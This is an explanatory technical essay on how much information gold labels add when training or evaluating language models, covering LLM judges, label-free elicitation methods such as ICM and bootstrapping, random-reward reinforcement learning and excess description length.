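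A random sample of gold labels may also miss a rare kind of input. If that kind makes up 1% of cases, there is about a 24% chance that 140 labels will include no example of it. And if the gold labels have a systematic error of their own, they cannot be used on their own to separate the truth from that error.

Weak supervisors combined with a few gold labels can beat any method that uses those gold labels alone. This happens when the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the truth, and the truth is spread over many of the directions the student can express. A good prior concentrates the truth in fewer directions, which makes weak labels less useful. In a simulation of that case, well-tuned training on gold labels overtook the weak supervisors after a few dozen labels.

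It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuned language models. When all of a network's parameters are updated, or new training settings are chosen for each mixture, the result is not linear in the labels. Li and Cai's experiments are also entirely synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. The experiments don't show how closely accuracy and value are related for real supervisors.

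### Gold labels for evaluation

Developers also use weak labels to measure a model's accuracy, usually by having another model judge its answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can rank models badly even when the judge is fairly accurate. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate on the MMLU exam, but using it to judge the ten best models of July 2024 changed their order substantially.

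A judge can even rank the more accurate of two models lower. Suppose a judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and both models are right wherever the judge is right. A model with 90% accuracy agrees with the judge on 94% of questions, because it differs only on the 6% where it corrects a mistake. A model with 95% accuracy corrects more mistakes, so it agrees with the judge on only 89% and gets a lower score.

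A few gold labels can correct this. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over a large number of answers, then uses gold labels on a small random sample to estimate how far off the judge is, and subtracts the difference. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the model's true accuracy. The number of gold labels that this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores. Even unlimited judge scores multiply the effective number of gold labels by at most

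1/(1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if all scores are yes-or-no, the samples are random, and the method does not model how the scores depend on the question. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's scores match the gold scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The multiplier is then at most 2, so the judge can replace at most half the gold labels.

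The saving is often smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge scores 90% of both its right and its wrong answers correctly, ρ² is 0.39 and the multiplier is 1.64. About 610 gold labels with the judge would then be as useful as 1,000 without it. A judge that ignored the answers and called a random 90% of them correct would agree with the gold scores 82% of the time, and its average score would be exactly right. It would save no gold labels, because the evaluator would need just as many to check that average.

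On MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, the best possible multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helped a little. The limit also rises when judging is easier than the task, reaching 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model's answers may not work as well for the other's.

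The factor of two does not apply to training, because a student can rely on a prior and an unbiased estimate cannot. In the naming problem, the model had already narrowed the possibilities to two, so 11 weak labels and no gold ones gave an average accuracy of 98.8%. Measuring a student's accuracy can take far more labels than training the student to reach it. If a student is right about 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy with a standard error of one point takes 900 gold labels, or at least 450 with the help of a judge no more accurate than the student.

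In weak-to-strong generalization, the student is by definition more accurate than its supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, the supervisor's scores agree with the gold scores exactly as often as its own answers are right. If the supervisor is at least 50% accurate, its labels can therefore replace at most half of the gold labels needed to measure the student's accuracy.

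## How well does the model do with no labels or random ones?

A zero-shot prompt is the simplest label-free baseline, but it often understates what a model can do without labels. Researchers have found several easy ways to raise this baseline, and each one reduces how much of the final accuracy can be attributed to the labels.

### Random labels in the prompt

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with 16 examples of the task, which had either gold or random labels. It tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Prompts with gold labels usually did much better than prompts with no examples, and switching to random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every case. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

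Random labels carry no evidence about which answers are right, so most of the gain had to come from something else in the examples. Min and colleagues changed one part of the examples at a time to find the source. Replacing the questions with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Replacing the answer words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in the usual arrangement, where the model predicts answers from questions. When the prompt listed questions without answers, or answers without questions, the examples were close to useless. An example with a random label still shows what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how to set out a reply.

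This looks like concept selection, and eight examples were enough for most of it. Adding more helped little, even with gold labels. But there were exceptions to the averages. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Deliberately wrong labels differ from random ones because, on a yes-or-no task, a label that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right.

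### Labels that predict one another

A model can also label its own training set. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a method for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The model then trains on those labels or gets them as examples in its prompt.

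The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

P = sum over all examples of log p(label | question, all the other labelled examples)

Apart from the sign and the base of the logarithm, this is the total codelength of the labels when the model predicts each one from the rest. On its own, it would reward labelling everything "true", since a label is easy to predict if all the others are the same. The full score therefore subtracts the number of contradictions:

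score = α × P − contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues wrote the rules for contradictions by hand, such as "two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right".

One of their illustrations uses four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label them true or false, but a claim and its reverse must get opposite labels, which leaves four. Of these, mutual predictability favours the two that treat honesty and correct code alike, because the model associates them with each other. It also favours calling both more harmless, because the model has learned what "harmless" means. The wording of the claims therefore settles which group is true and which is false, the 1 bit that would otherwise have to come from a label.

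Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight examples that have random labels. At each step it picks an example, has the model predict its label from the others, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, though less often as the search goes on, so that it can recover from a poor start.

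The experiments used Llama 3.1 models and between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples for the first three tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this maths solution correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one human label per example) |
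| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | about 65% | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

On the maths solutions, the score with gold labels was about 30 points above the zero-shot score but only 1.1 points above the score with ICM labels. If ICM is the best label-free baseline, the gold labels contributed only those 1.1 points. On Alpaca, the score with human labels was lower than the score with ICM labels.

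On the blog task, annotators were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model with ICM labels. Human labels would therefore have been weak here, and prompts containing them did not bring out what the model could do.

To test whether the models simply tolerate wrong labels on these tasks, Wen and colleagues made another set of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These always gave substantially worse results. The researchers suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) puts this idea in theoretical terms, describing such methods as description-length regularisation, a preference for behaviour that the pretrained model can encode briefly.

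A method that uses no labels, such as ICM, cannot find a concept that the model has no tendency to favour. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The prompt asked which poem was better, without stating this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. A short sentence could have supplied the missing information, but neither the poems nor what the model had learned about good poems contained it.

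### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, which tests the components of ICM separately on the same four datasets. One component is a prompt with random labels. Another is bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next round's prompt. The researchers usually ran two rounds. The first used zero-shot predictions in prompts with eight examples, and the second used the first round's predictions in prompts with up to 128.

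They also enforced consistency between rounds. For each maths problem, they took the solution that the model rated most likely to be correct. They marked it correct, along with any others that reached the same answer, and marked the rest wrong. If the model predicted that none of the solutions were correct, they marked them all wrong.

They then measured how much of the gap between zero-shot and gold-label accuracy each method closed:

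| Method | Share of the gap closed by prompting | Share closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover different datasets. In the fine-tuning column, the model trained on the predictions it made when its prompt contained random labels, not on the random labels themselves.

With prompting, between 7% and 47% of the gain from gold labels over the zero-shot prompt remains when they are compared with random labels instead, and at most 17% remains when they are compared with consistent bootstrapping. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, and 16 examples with gold labels raised it to 68%. The gain from gold labels was therefore about 17 points over the zero-shot prompt, but seven over random labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random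 label came within a point of the best result with gold labels.

Random labels do not always give the best baseline. On the blog posts, they did worse than no examples, while one round of bootstrapping matched gold labels. Zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, ten points higher than Wen and colleagues found, and accuracy with gold labels was about 78%. That left a gap of about three points to explain, down from about 15.

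Shrivastava and colleagues think differences in the prompt may partly explain this. The original prompts ended in a space, which is unusual for Llama because it normally processes a space as part of the next word. The model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt had an extra space at the end, it gave a number of kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot results slightly and results with random labels more.

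They had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required gold labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems, although one member of the original team had replicated the main findings with separate code and a different model.

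ICM is also slow, because each new label requires the model to predict all the existing ones again. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Consistent bootstrapping is the better choice for anyone who only wants a baseline to subtract.

### Two thousand labels or thirty thousand

These results depend on the size of the training set. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many gold labels as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% within two passes through the data.

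The collapse happened because the model relabeled examples as it trained. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but bootstrapping with consistency still did no better on the large set than on the small one. ICM was not tested at this size.

They conclude that larger runs probably teach the model something new. On this reading, the first 2,000 gold labels mostly bring out a concept the model already has, which is why self-generated labels can replace them, and the next 28,000 teach it facts about the task that it lacks.

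I think that is likely, but the result could have another explanation. Self-generated labels contain the model's systematic errors, and generating more of them repeats those errors. Gold labels could do better by correcting a slightly wrong concept, even if the right one was also available from pretraining. Under either explanation, the gold labels add information that more unlabelled examples did not.

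Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained larger models to judge chatbot replies. For Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs of replies beat training on 512 human labels by 6%, but training on 5,000 human labels beat ICM. On two difficult test sets where most of the trained models scored close to chance, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM stayed slightly ahead even of training on 5,000 human labels. Researchers who test only a few hundred labels can therefore conclude that labels add nothing, even when a few thousand would have added a good deal.

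### A consistency rule that contains the answers

Part of the TruthfulQA result comes from gold labels. The dataset has several answers to each question, and the model has to label each one true or false. Wen and colleagues describe their rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", which anybody could write without seeing a label. But Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the rule Wen and colleagues used required two answers to receive the same predicted label if their gold labels matched, and different predicted labels if they didn't.

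Suppose a question has six answers, each labeled true or false. There are 64 ways to label them, and this rule leaves two. The gold labels have already sorted the answers into groups, so the model only has to pick the true group, which takes 1 bit instead of 6. If the model is sure about even one answer, that determines the labels of the other five.

In some cases the model doesn't need to be sure about any of the answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its country's government, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the gold label "false", so the rule requires them to be all true or all false. They cannot all be true, so the model can label all four correctly without knowing anything about the cities. A rule based on the question alone, that at most one of the four is true, would have left five possibilities.

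Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky rule to make their results comparable. Their TruthfulQA figures for consistent methods and ICM's 90.9% are therefore too high as label-free baselines. GPT-4o's labels trailed ICM's by nine points on TruthfulQA but by only two or three on the other tasks, and the leak may explain some of the difference. The rules for the other datasets do not leak. The GSM8K rules, for example, use only the numerical answers in the solutions.

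### When the wanted concept is not the obvious one

These datasets also suit label-free methods unusually well. True and false examples are about equally common, every question has an answer, and no other feature stands out more than the one the researchers want. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise what happened when they removed these advantages. The full results are in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the paper in which most methods tracked the leaning of political statements instead of their truth.

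They tested prompting methods and linear probes. A linear probe scores the truth of a claim using a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. It can learn the weights without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does this by looking for weights that give confident and opposite scores to a claim followed by "yes" and the same claim followed by "no". They also tested probes trained on gold labels from a much easier task, which was to compare the sizes of numbers.

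In the first test, the model received a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem, with a remark that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When one solution instead had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, most methods stayed within five points of their usual accuracy, and when one had its tense changed, most stayed within two. The professor's opinion was presumably the most salient of the three features.

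A clear prompt often did not prevent this. When the researchers asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting, which had done so well on the easier datasets, gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness.

In another test, the model had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method had an AUC above 0.75. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which had not used the unbalanced examples, did better. Its AUC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B. Canavan and colleagues say that performance was already poor with balanced examples, because of features such as answer length, so imbalance explains only part of the failure.

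An imbalance between right and wrong training examples did not always hurt CCS. On maths solutions, it did as well as usual or better when every training example was wrong, but much worse when every example was right. The researchers had not expected it to work with only wrong examples, because the method's usual preparation of the activations should have removed the information about truth.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. The test measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores. If maths scores have a variance of 4, opinions have a variance of 1, and the averages are equal, the share is 4/5, or 80%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the share is 50%. Every method that lacked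 gold labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### What a label-free run takes for granted

Comparing a label-free baseline with a labelled run is fair only if both get the same information from people, starting with the task description. The phrase "more helpful and harmless" helps a great deal on Alpaca, and leaving out a phrase about the sun made the poem task impossible. When the description doesn't specify the task well enough, as happened with the sexually explicit comments, the run depends on the intended concept being the most salient one.

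Methods often build in an assumption about class balance. Shrivastava and colleagues filled their bootstrapping prompts with equal numbers of examples that the model had called true and false. With 512 command sequences, 99% of them safe, a balanced prompt of 32 examples would need 16 malicious ones. The whole set contains only about five, so at least 11 of the 16 would be mislabeled.

Consistency rules can also contain a hidden assumption about label balance. On Alpaca, every claim that reply A is better than reply B appears with its reverse, and the two must get opposite labels. This doesn't indicate which reply is better, but it guarantees that exactly half the labels are "true". When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the rule made results only moderately worse.

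Other rules contain real knowledge of the task. For example, at most one of four different answers to a maths problem can be right, which reduces the possible labellings from 16 to five, or from 4 bits to about 2.3. Using this rule is legitimate because it holds for any maths problem. But it requires several candidate answers to every question, and many real tasks provide only one.

Gold labels can also affect the results when researchers use them to choose settings. CCS does not determine whether a high score means true or false, so Canavan and colleagues scored their unsupervised probes in whichever direction gave the higher AUC. This is the naming problem again, and it uses 1 bit of information from the gold labels. It also inflates the scores of weak probes. A probe that guesses at random on 100 balanced yes-or-no questions will average about 54% accuracy if researchers always report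 the better direction.

They also took the activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the ordinary maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this choice can use up to 5 bits of label information. Neither choice undermines their conclusion, since the methods failed despite the help. In a study that reported success, the same choices would inflate the label-free baseline and so understate how much the labels add.

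### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning has produced an even stranger baseline. In the usual version for maths, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives a reward of 1 to those whose final answer matches the gold answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this reward with worse ones. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which it started at 49.4%:

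| What earns the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the gold answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gold answers added 7.7 points over coin flips and two points over the model's own most common answers, which also require no gold labels.

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code, and those solutions were more often correct. Training on any of the bad rewards raised that share to around 90% or more. Shao and colleagues got part of the improvement without training, raising accuracy by 15 points by making each solution start with "Let's solve this using Python". Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning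 should at least beat an ordinary prompt with a few examples before anyone says that it has improved a model's reasoning.

The effect depends heavily on the model family. In tests by Shao and colleagues, bad rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The Python prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B did clearly better with gold answers than with the other rewards on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

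Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards can improve a model. The training method compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem, so random rewards should push the model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the gains to benchmark answers that Qwen models memorised in pretraining.

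In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model much, and they report that random rewards improve some Llama models too. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two snapshots of the same OLMo model on identical solutions with identical random rewards. With one set of solutions, the later snapshot gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. The quality of the solutions cannot explain the difference, since both snapshots trained on the same ones. Memorised answers are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the test used newly generated arithmetic problems.

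They then followed the model through pretraining:

| Training so far | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens (pieces of text) | Low | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion, the end of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion more, from selected higher-quality data | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

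At the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added about 75 points more than random ones, a large difference that the Qwen results don't show. The gap is still consistent with selection, since random rewards may be a poor way to bring out an ability the model already has.

How much random rewards improve accuracy depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

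The outcome also varies a lot from run to run. The mean gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, and across 12 snapshots from late in training, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, close to its 76% with correct rewards. When the rewards were flipped on half the questions, which leaves no information in them, the model did not learn.

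A researcher who reports only the best of 32 random-reward runs has used gold labels to choose it. The mean over all the runs requires no such choice, so it is the fairer baseline to subtract.

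## How many bits does training on labels put into the model?

Subtracting a label-free baseline shows how many points of accuracy the labels added, but not how much information the model needed from them. Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") estimates that information in bits. The model predicts the first label, and the researcher records the label's codelength, which is short if the model expected that label. The model then trains on the label, predicts the second one with its updated parameters, and continues this way through the dataset.

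Donoway and colleagues explain the procedure with two people. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and both have identical copies of a pretrained model. Alice wants Bob to have her fine-tuned model, but it has billions of parameters, so she sends him the labels instead. She compresses the first label using the model's prediction, and Bob decompresses it using the same prediction from his copy. Both then train on it in exactly the same way, which keeps the copies identical. As the predictions improve, the messages get shorter. Their total length is

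description length = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the codelength of label i under the model trained on the labels before it.

Bob ends up with both the labels and the trained model, so the total covers the cost of both. To estimate the model's share, we can subtract what the labels would have cost if the model had been trained from the start. Whitney and colleagues did this in 2021 with the surplus description length (SDL):

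SDL = description length − n × L*

Here L* is the lowest average loss on new labels that the model could reach with any setting of its parameters. Nobody usually knows L*, so Donoway and colleagues replace it with the average loss that the final model actually reaches on new labels. This gives the excess description length:

EDL = description length − n × L_test

EDL is never larger than SDL, because the final model cannot do better than the best possible one. On a plot of loss against labels seen, EDL is the area between the curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar area to define simplicity, so a model is simple if it takes few examples to learn.

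Blier and Ollivier used prequential coding on neural networks in 2018. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recounts that they got much shorter codes with it than with the variational method, which adds an explicit penalty for the complexity of the parameters. Prequential coding is also convenient, because the description length is the sum of the losses from the first pass through the data, which most training programs record anyway. Later passes don't add to the description length, since Bob already has the labels, but they can lower the final loss and so raise EDL.

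### Two invented runs

Suppose two models each train on six yes-or-no labels:

| | Codelengths in bits | Description length | Final test loss | EDL | Improvement per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

EDL is 2.5 − 6 × 0.2 = 1.3 bits for the quick learner and 5.4 − 6 × 0.7 = 1.2 bits for the slow learner. The models absorbed nearly the same amount, but the quick learner's loss fell by 0.8 bits and the slow learner's by only 0.3. The slow learner therefore absorbed 4 bits for each bit its loss fell, compared with 1.6 for the quick learner.

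If the slow learner could have reached a loss of 0.2 with more data, its SDL is 4.2 bits. This is 3 bits more than its EDL, and the difference comes from what it has yet to learn.

The total alone hardly separates the two runs, so Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per label changes with the size of the dataset. Suppose that each codelength in the table is also the model's test loss at that point, and that training could have stopped after any label. EDL per label would then be:

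| Labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Slow learner | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

They associate a falling curve with elicitation, because extra labels soon become redundant, and a rising one with teaching.

### What the theory guarantees

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if the training and test labels are drawn independently from the same source and no training step raises the model's expected loss on new labels. Before the model trains on a label, that label is like any test label, so its expected codelength equals the model's test loss then. Average EDL is therefore the sum, over all training steps, of the test loss at that step minus the final test loss. If training never raises the expected loss, none of these differences is negative.

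The same sum limits how much the model can have improved. The difference at the first step is the whole improvement, and no later difference is larger, so under the same conditions

EDL / n ≤ improvement per label ≤ EDL

For the quick learner, 0.8 lies between the limits of 0.22 and 1.3. The limits move further apart as n grows. A model that absorbs 10 bits from 1,000 labels could have improved by anything from 0.01 bits per label to the full amount it had to gain.

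The condition about training steps fails if the learning rate is so high that the loss oscillates, or if training continues until the model memorises its training labels and gets worse at predicting new ones. EDL can then be negative, meaning the model predicts new labels worse at the end than it did on average during the first pass.

EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose the quick learner had used a much lower learning rate, so that its first-pass losses were 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and had then reached the same final loss of 0.2 after more passes. Its EDL would be 3.3 bits instead of 1.3, from the same labels. Donoway and colleagues consider this desirable, since training methods differ in how efficiently they use data. But a low learning rate can make elicitation look more like teaching, so comparisons need to use the same training method.

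Batch size has a similar effect. With batches of 32, the model predicts the first 32 labels before any update, so its expected loss on each is the starting loss. If the loss eventually falls by 0.8 bits per label, the expected EDL is at least 32 × 0.8 = 25.6 bits, even if one label would have been enough to produce that drop.

A small EDL is also hard to measure in a large dataset, because it is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose the loss varies from label to label with a standard deviation of 0.9 bits. The sum over 1,000 training labels then has a standard error of about 28 bits. A test set of 2,000 labels adds an error of 0.02 bits per label, or 20 bits over the 1,000 training labels. If the labels had added 10 bits by selecting a concept, a single run would probably not show it. Testing every intermediate model on the same large test set would remove much of this noise.

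### Random labels

When labels are coin flips, a well-calibrated model has a loss of 1 bit per label in both training and testing, so EDL is zero regardless of the dataset's size. Donoway and colleagues use this to show that EDL measures what generalises rather than how much data or effort went into training.

The proof assumes that the model does not become overconfident. Suppose a model is trained on 100 coin flips, with a loss of 1 bit on each in the first pass, and then memorises them over many more passes. If it now assigns 90% probability to an arbitrary answer on each new input, its average test loss is 1.74 bits and its EDL is −74 bits.

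A pretrained model can also have a positive EDL on labels that reveal nothing about individual inputs. Shuffling the labels among the inputs, for example, keeps the share of each answer the same. If 99% of the labels are "safe", a model that starts at even odds can learn this share from the shuffled labels and cut its loss from 1 bit per label to 0.08. EDL on shuffled labels is therefore a baseline in bits, much like the accuracy a model reaches with random labels in its prompt. Subtracting this baseline from the EDL on the real labels leaves roughly what the model learned from the pairing of inputs and labels.

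Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a related measure that does count memorised labels. They subtract the final model's loss on its training labels, rather than on new labels, and call the result the prequential regret. For the 100 memorised coin flips, the regret is close to 100 bits. They prove that the average regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters, under a condition that typically holds when the model fits its training labels closely and many other sets of labels would have led to the same parameters.

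Yang and colleagues could not check this condition directly, so they tested whether regret correlates with generalisation. Across 540 image classifiers, the correlation between regret and the gap between training and test loss was 0.92, so models that gained more bits from their labels tended to generalise worse. In another set of 99 classifiers, three had negative regret because they had barely learned to fit their training data.

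### Can one label supply many bits?

Donoway and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no label can give a learner much more than one bit if it settles which of many concepts is right. Their formal example assumes that there are m equally likely concepts, that only one of them predicts the label that appears, and that the same number of concepts predict each possible label.

With eight concepts and two possible labels, the two conditions contradict each other, because one requires four concepts to predict each label and the other requires only one concept to predict the label that appears. Both can hold only if there are exactly as many possible labels as concepts. With eight of each, the label takes 3 bits to encode, but a choice among eight answers can always carry 3 bits.

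Part of the claim survives if we drop the condition that every label has equal support. Suppose seven of the eight concepts predict "no" for some input and one predicts "yes". A "yes" has a probability of 1/8, costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits and identifies the concept at once. But it appears only one time in eight. The other seven times, the label is "no", which costs 0.19 bits and rules out a single concept. The average is

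(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 0.19 = 0.54 bits

If a model starts with 1,024 equally likely concepts and only one of them predicts "yes" for a given input, a "yes" label on that input would supply 10 bits. But the label would almost always be "no", which rules out only one concept, so it would supply 0.011 bits on average. When the prior is accurate, a yes-or-no label never supplies more than one bit on average.

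Donoway and colleagues also state that the mutual information between a label and the right concept (the average amount that one reveals about the other) can be as large as log₂ m even when the label's entropy is small. This is wrong, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable.

Encoding a label can take more than one bit on average if the learner's prior is inaccurate. For a model that is 99% sure of its answers but right only half the time, it takes about 3.3 bits per label. Demonstrations such as worked solutions can also contain much more than one bit.

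A single bit can still have a large effect. In the naming problem, where the model lacks only the names of its two groups of solutions, one gold label supplies 1 bit and reduces the loss on every later label by 1 bit. Across a thousand new solutions, that reduces the total loss by a thousand bits. A few bits can therefore unlock an ability, as Donoway and colleagues argue, even though an average yes-or-no label cannot supply many.

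### Many separate facts

Teaching looks different when a task consists of many unrelated facts. In another of their toy models, there are K facts, each training example reveals one at random, and learning a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up again. They find that

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], with u = n/K

For the newcomer learning which of 200 mushroom species are safe, K is 200 and Δ is 1 bit. If every species is equally common, the formula gives:

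| Mushrooms labelled | Species learned | EDL in bits | EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 79 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 358 | 167 | 107 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 192 | 0.19 |

EDL per label rises because each new fact also increases how much the earlier labels contribute to EDL. After 100 labels, the newcomer has learned 79 facts at 1 bit each, but the labels of 100 new mushrooms would still take 61 bits to encode because many belong to unfamiliar species. EDL is therefore 79 − 61 = 18 bits. EDL can thus be much smaller than the number of bits a learner has acquired while much of the task remains unknown.

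In Donoway and colleagues' formula, EDL stops accelerating at 200 mushrooms, and EDL per label peaks at 358. This contradicts their statement that EDL accelerates as the learner approaches full coverage, which takes about 1,180 mushrooms on average. The peak moves if some species are rare.

Learning facts about rare inputs hardly affects EDL. A rule that reduces the loss by 1 bit on 1% of inputs reduces the average loss by only 0.01 bits. If a supervisor is wrong only about a rare kind of input, a student could learn that error with very little effect on its EDL, however important those inputs are.

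The format of the answers can also distort EDL. Suppose the first example teaches a model to begin with "The answer is", which saves 3 bits on every later example. If the model learns nothing else, EDL falls from 3 bits per example after one example to 0.3 after ten. If it then starts to learn the task itself, the curve turns upwards. A researcher who stopped at ten examples would see the falling curve typical of elicitation, even though the model could not yet do the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

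### Tests on language models

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies EDL to language models of several families and sizes. The tasks are arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The numbers below come from the preview that Donoway and colleagues gave in January.

The previewed experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Across these models, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew if the model already had the ability a task needed. If the model had to learn the ability, EDL per token rose at first. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero.

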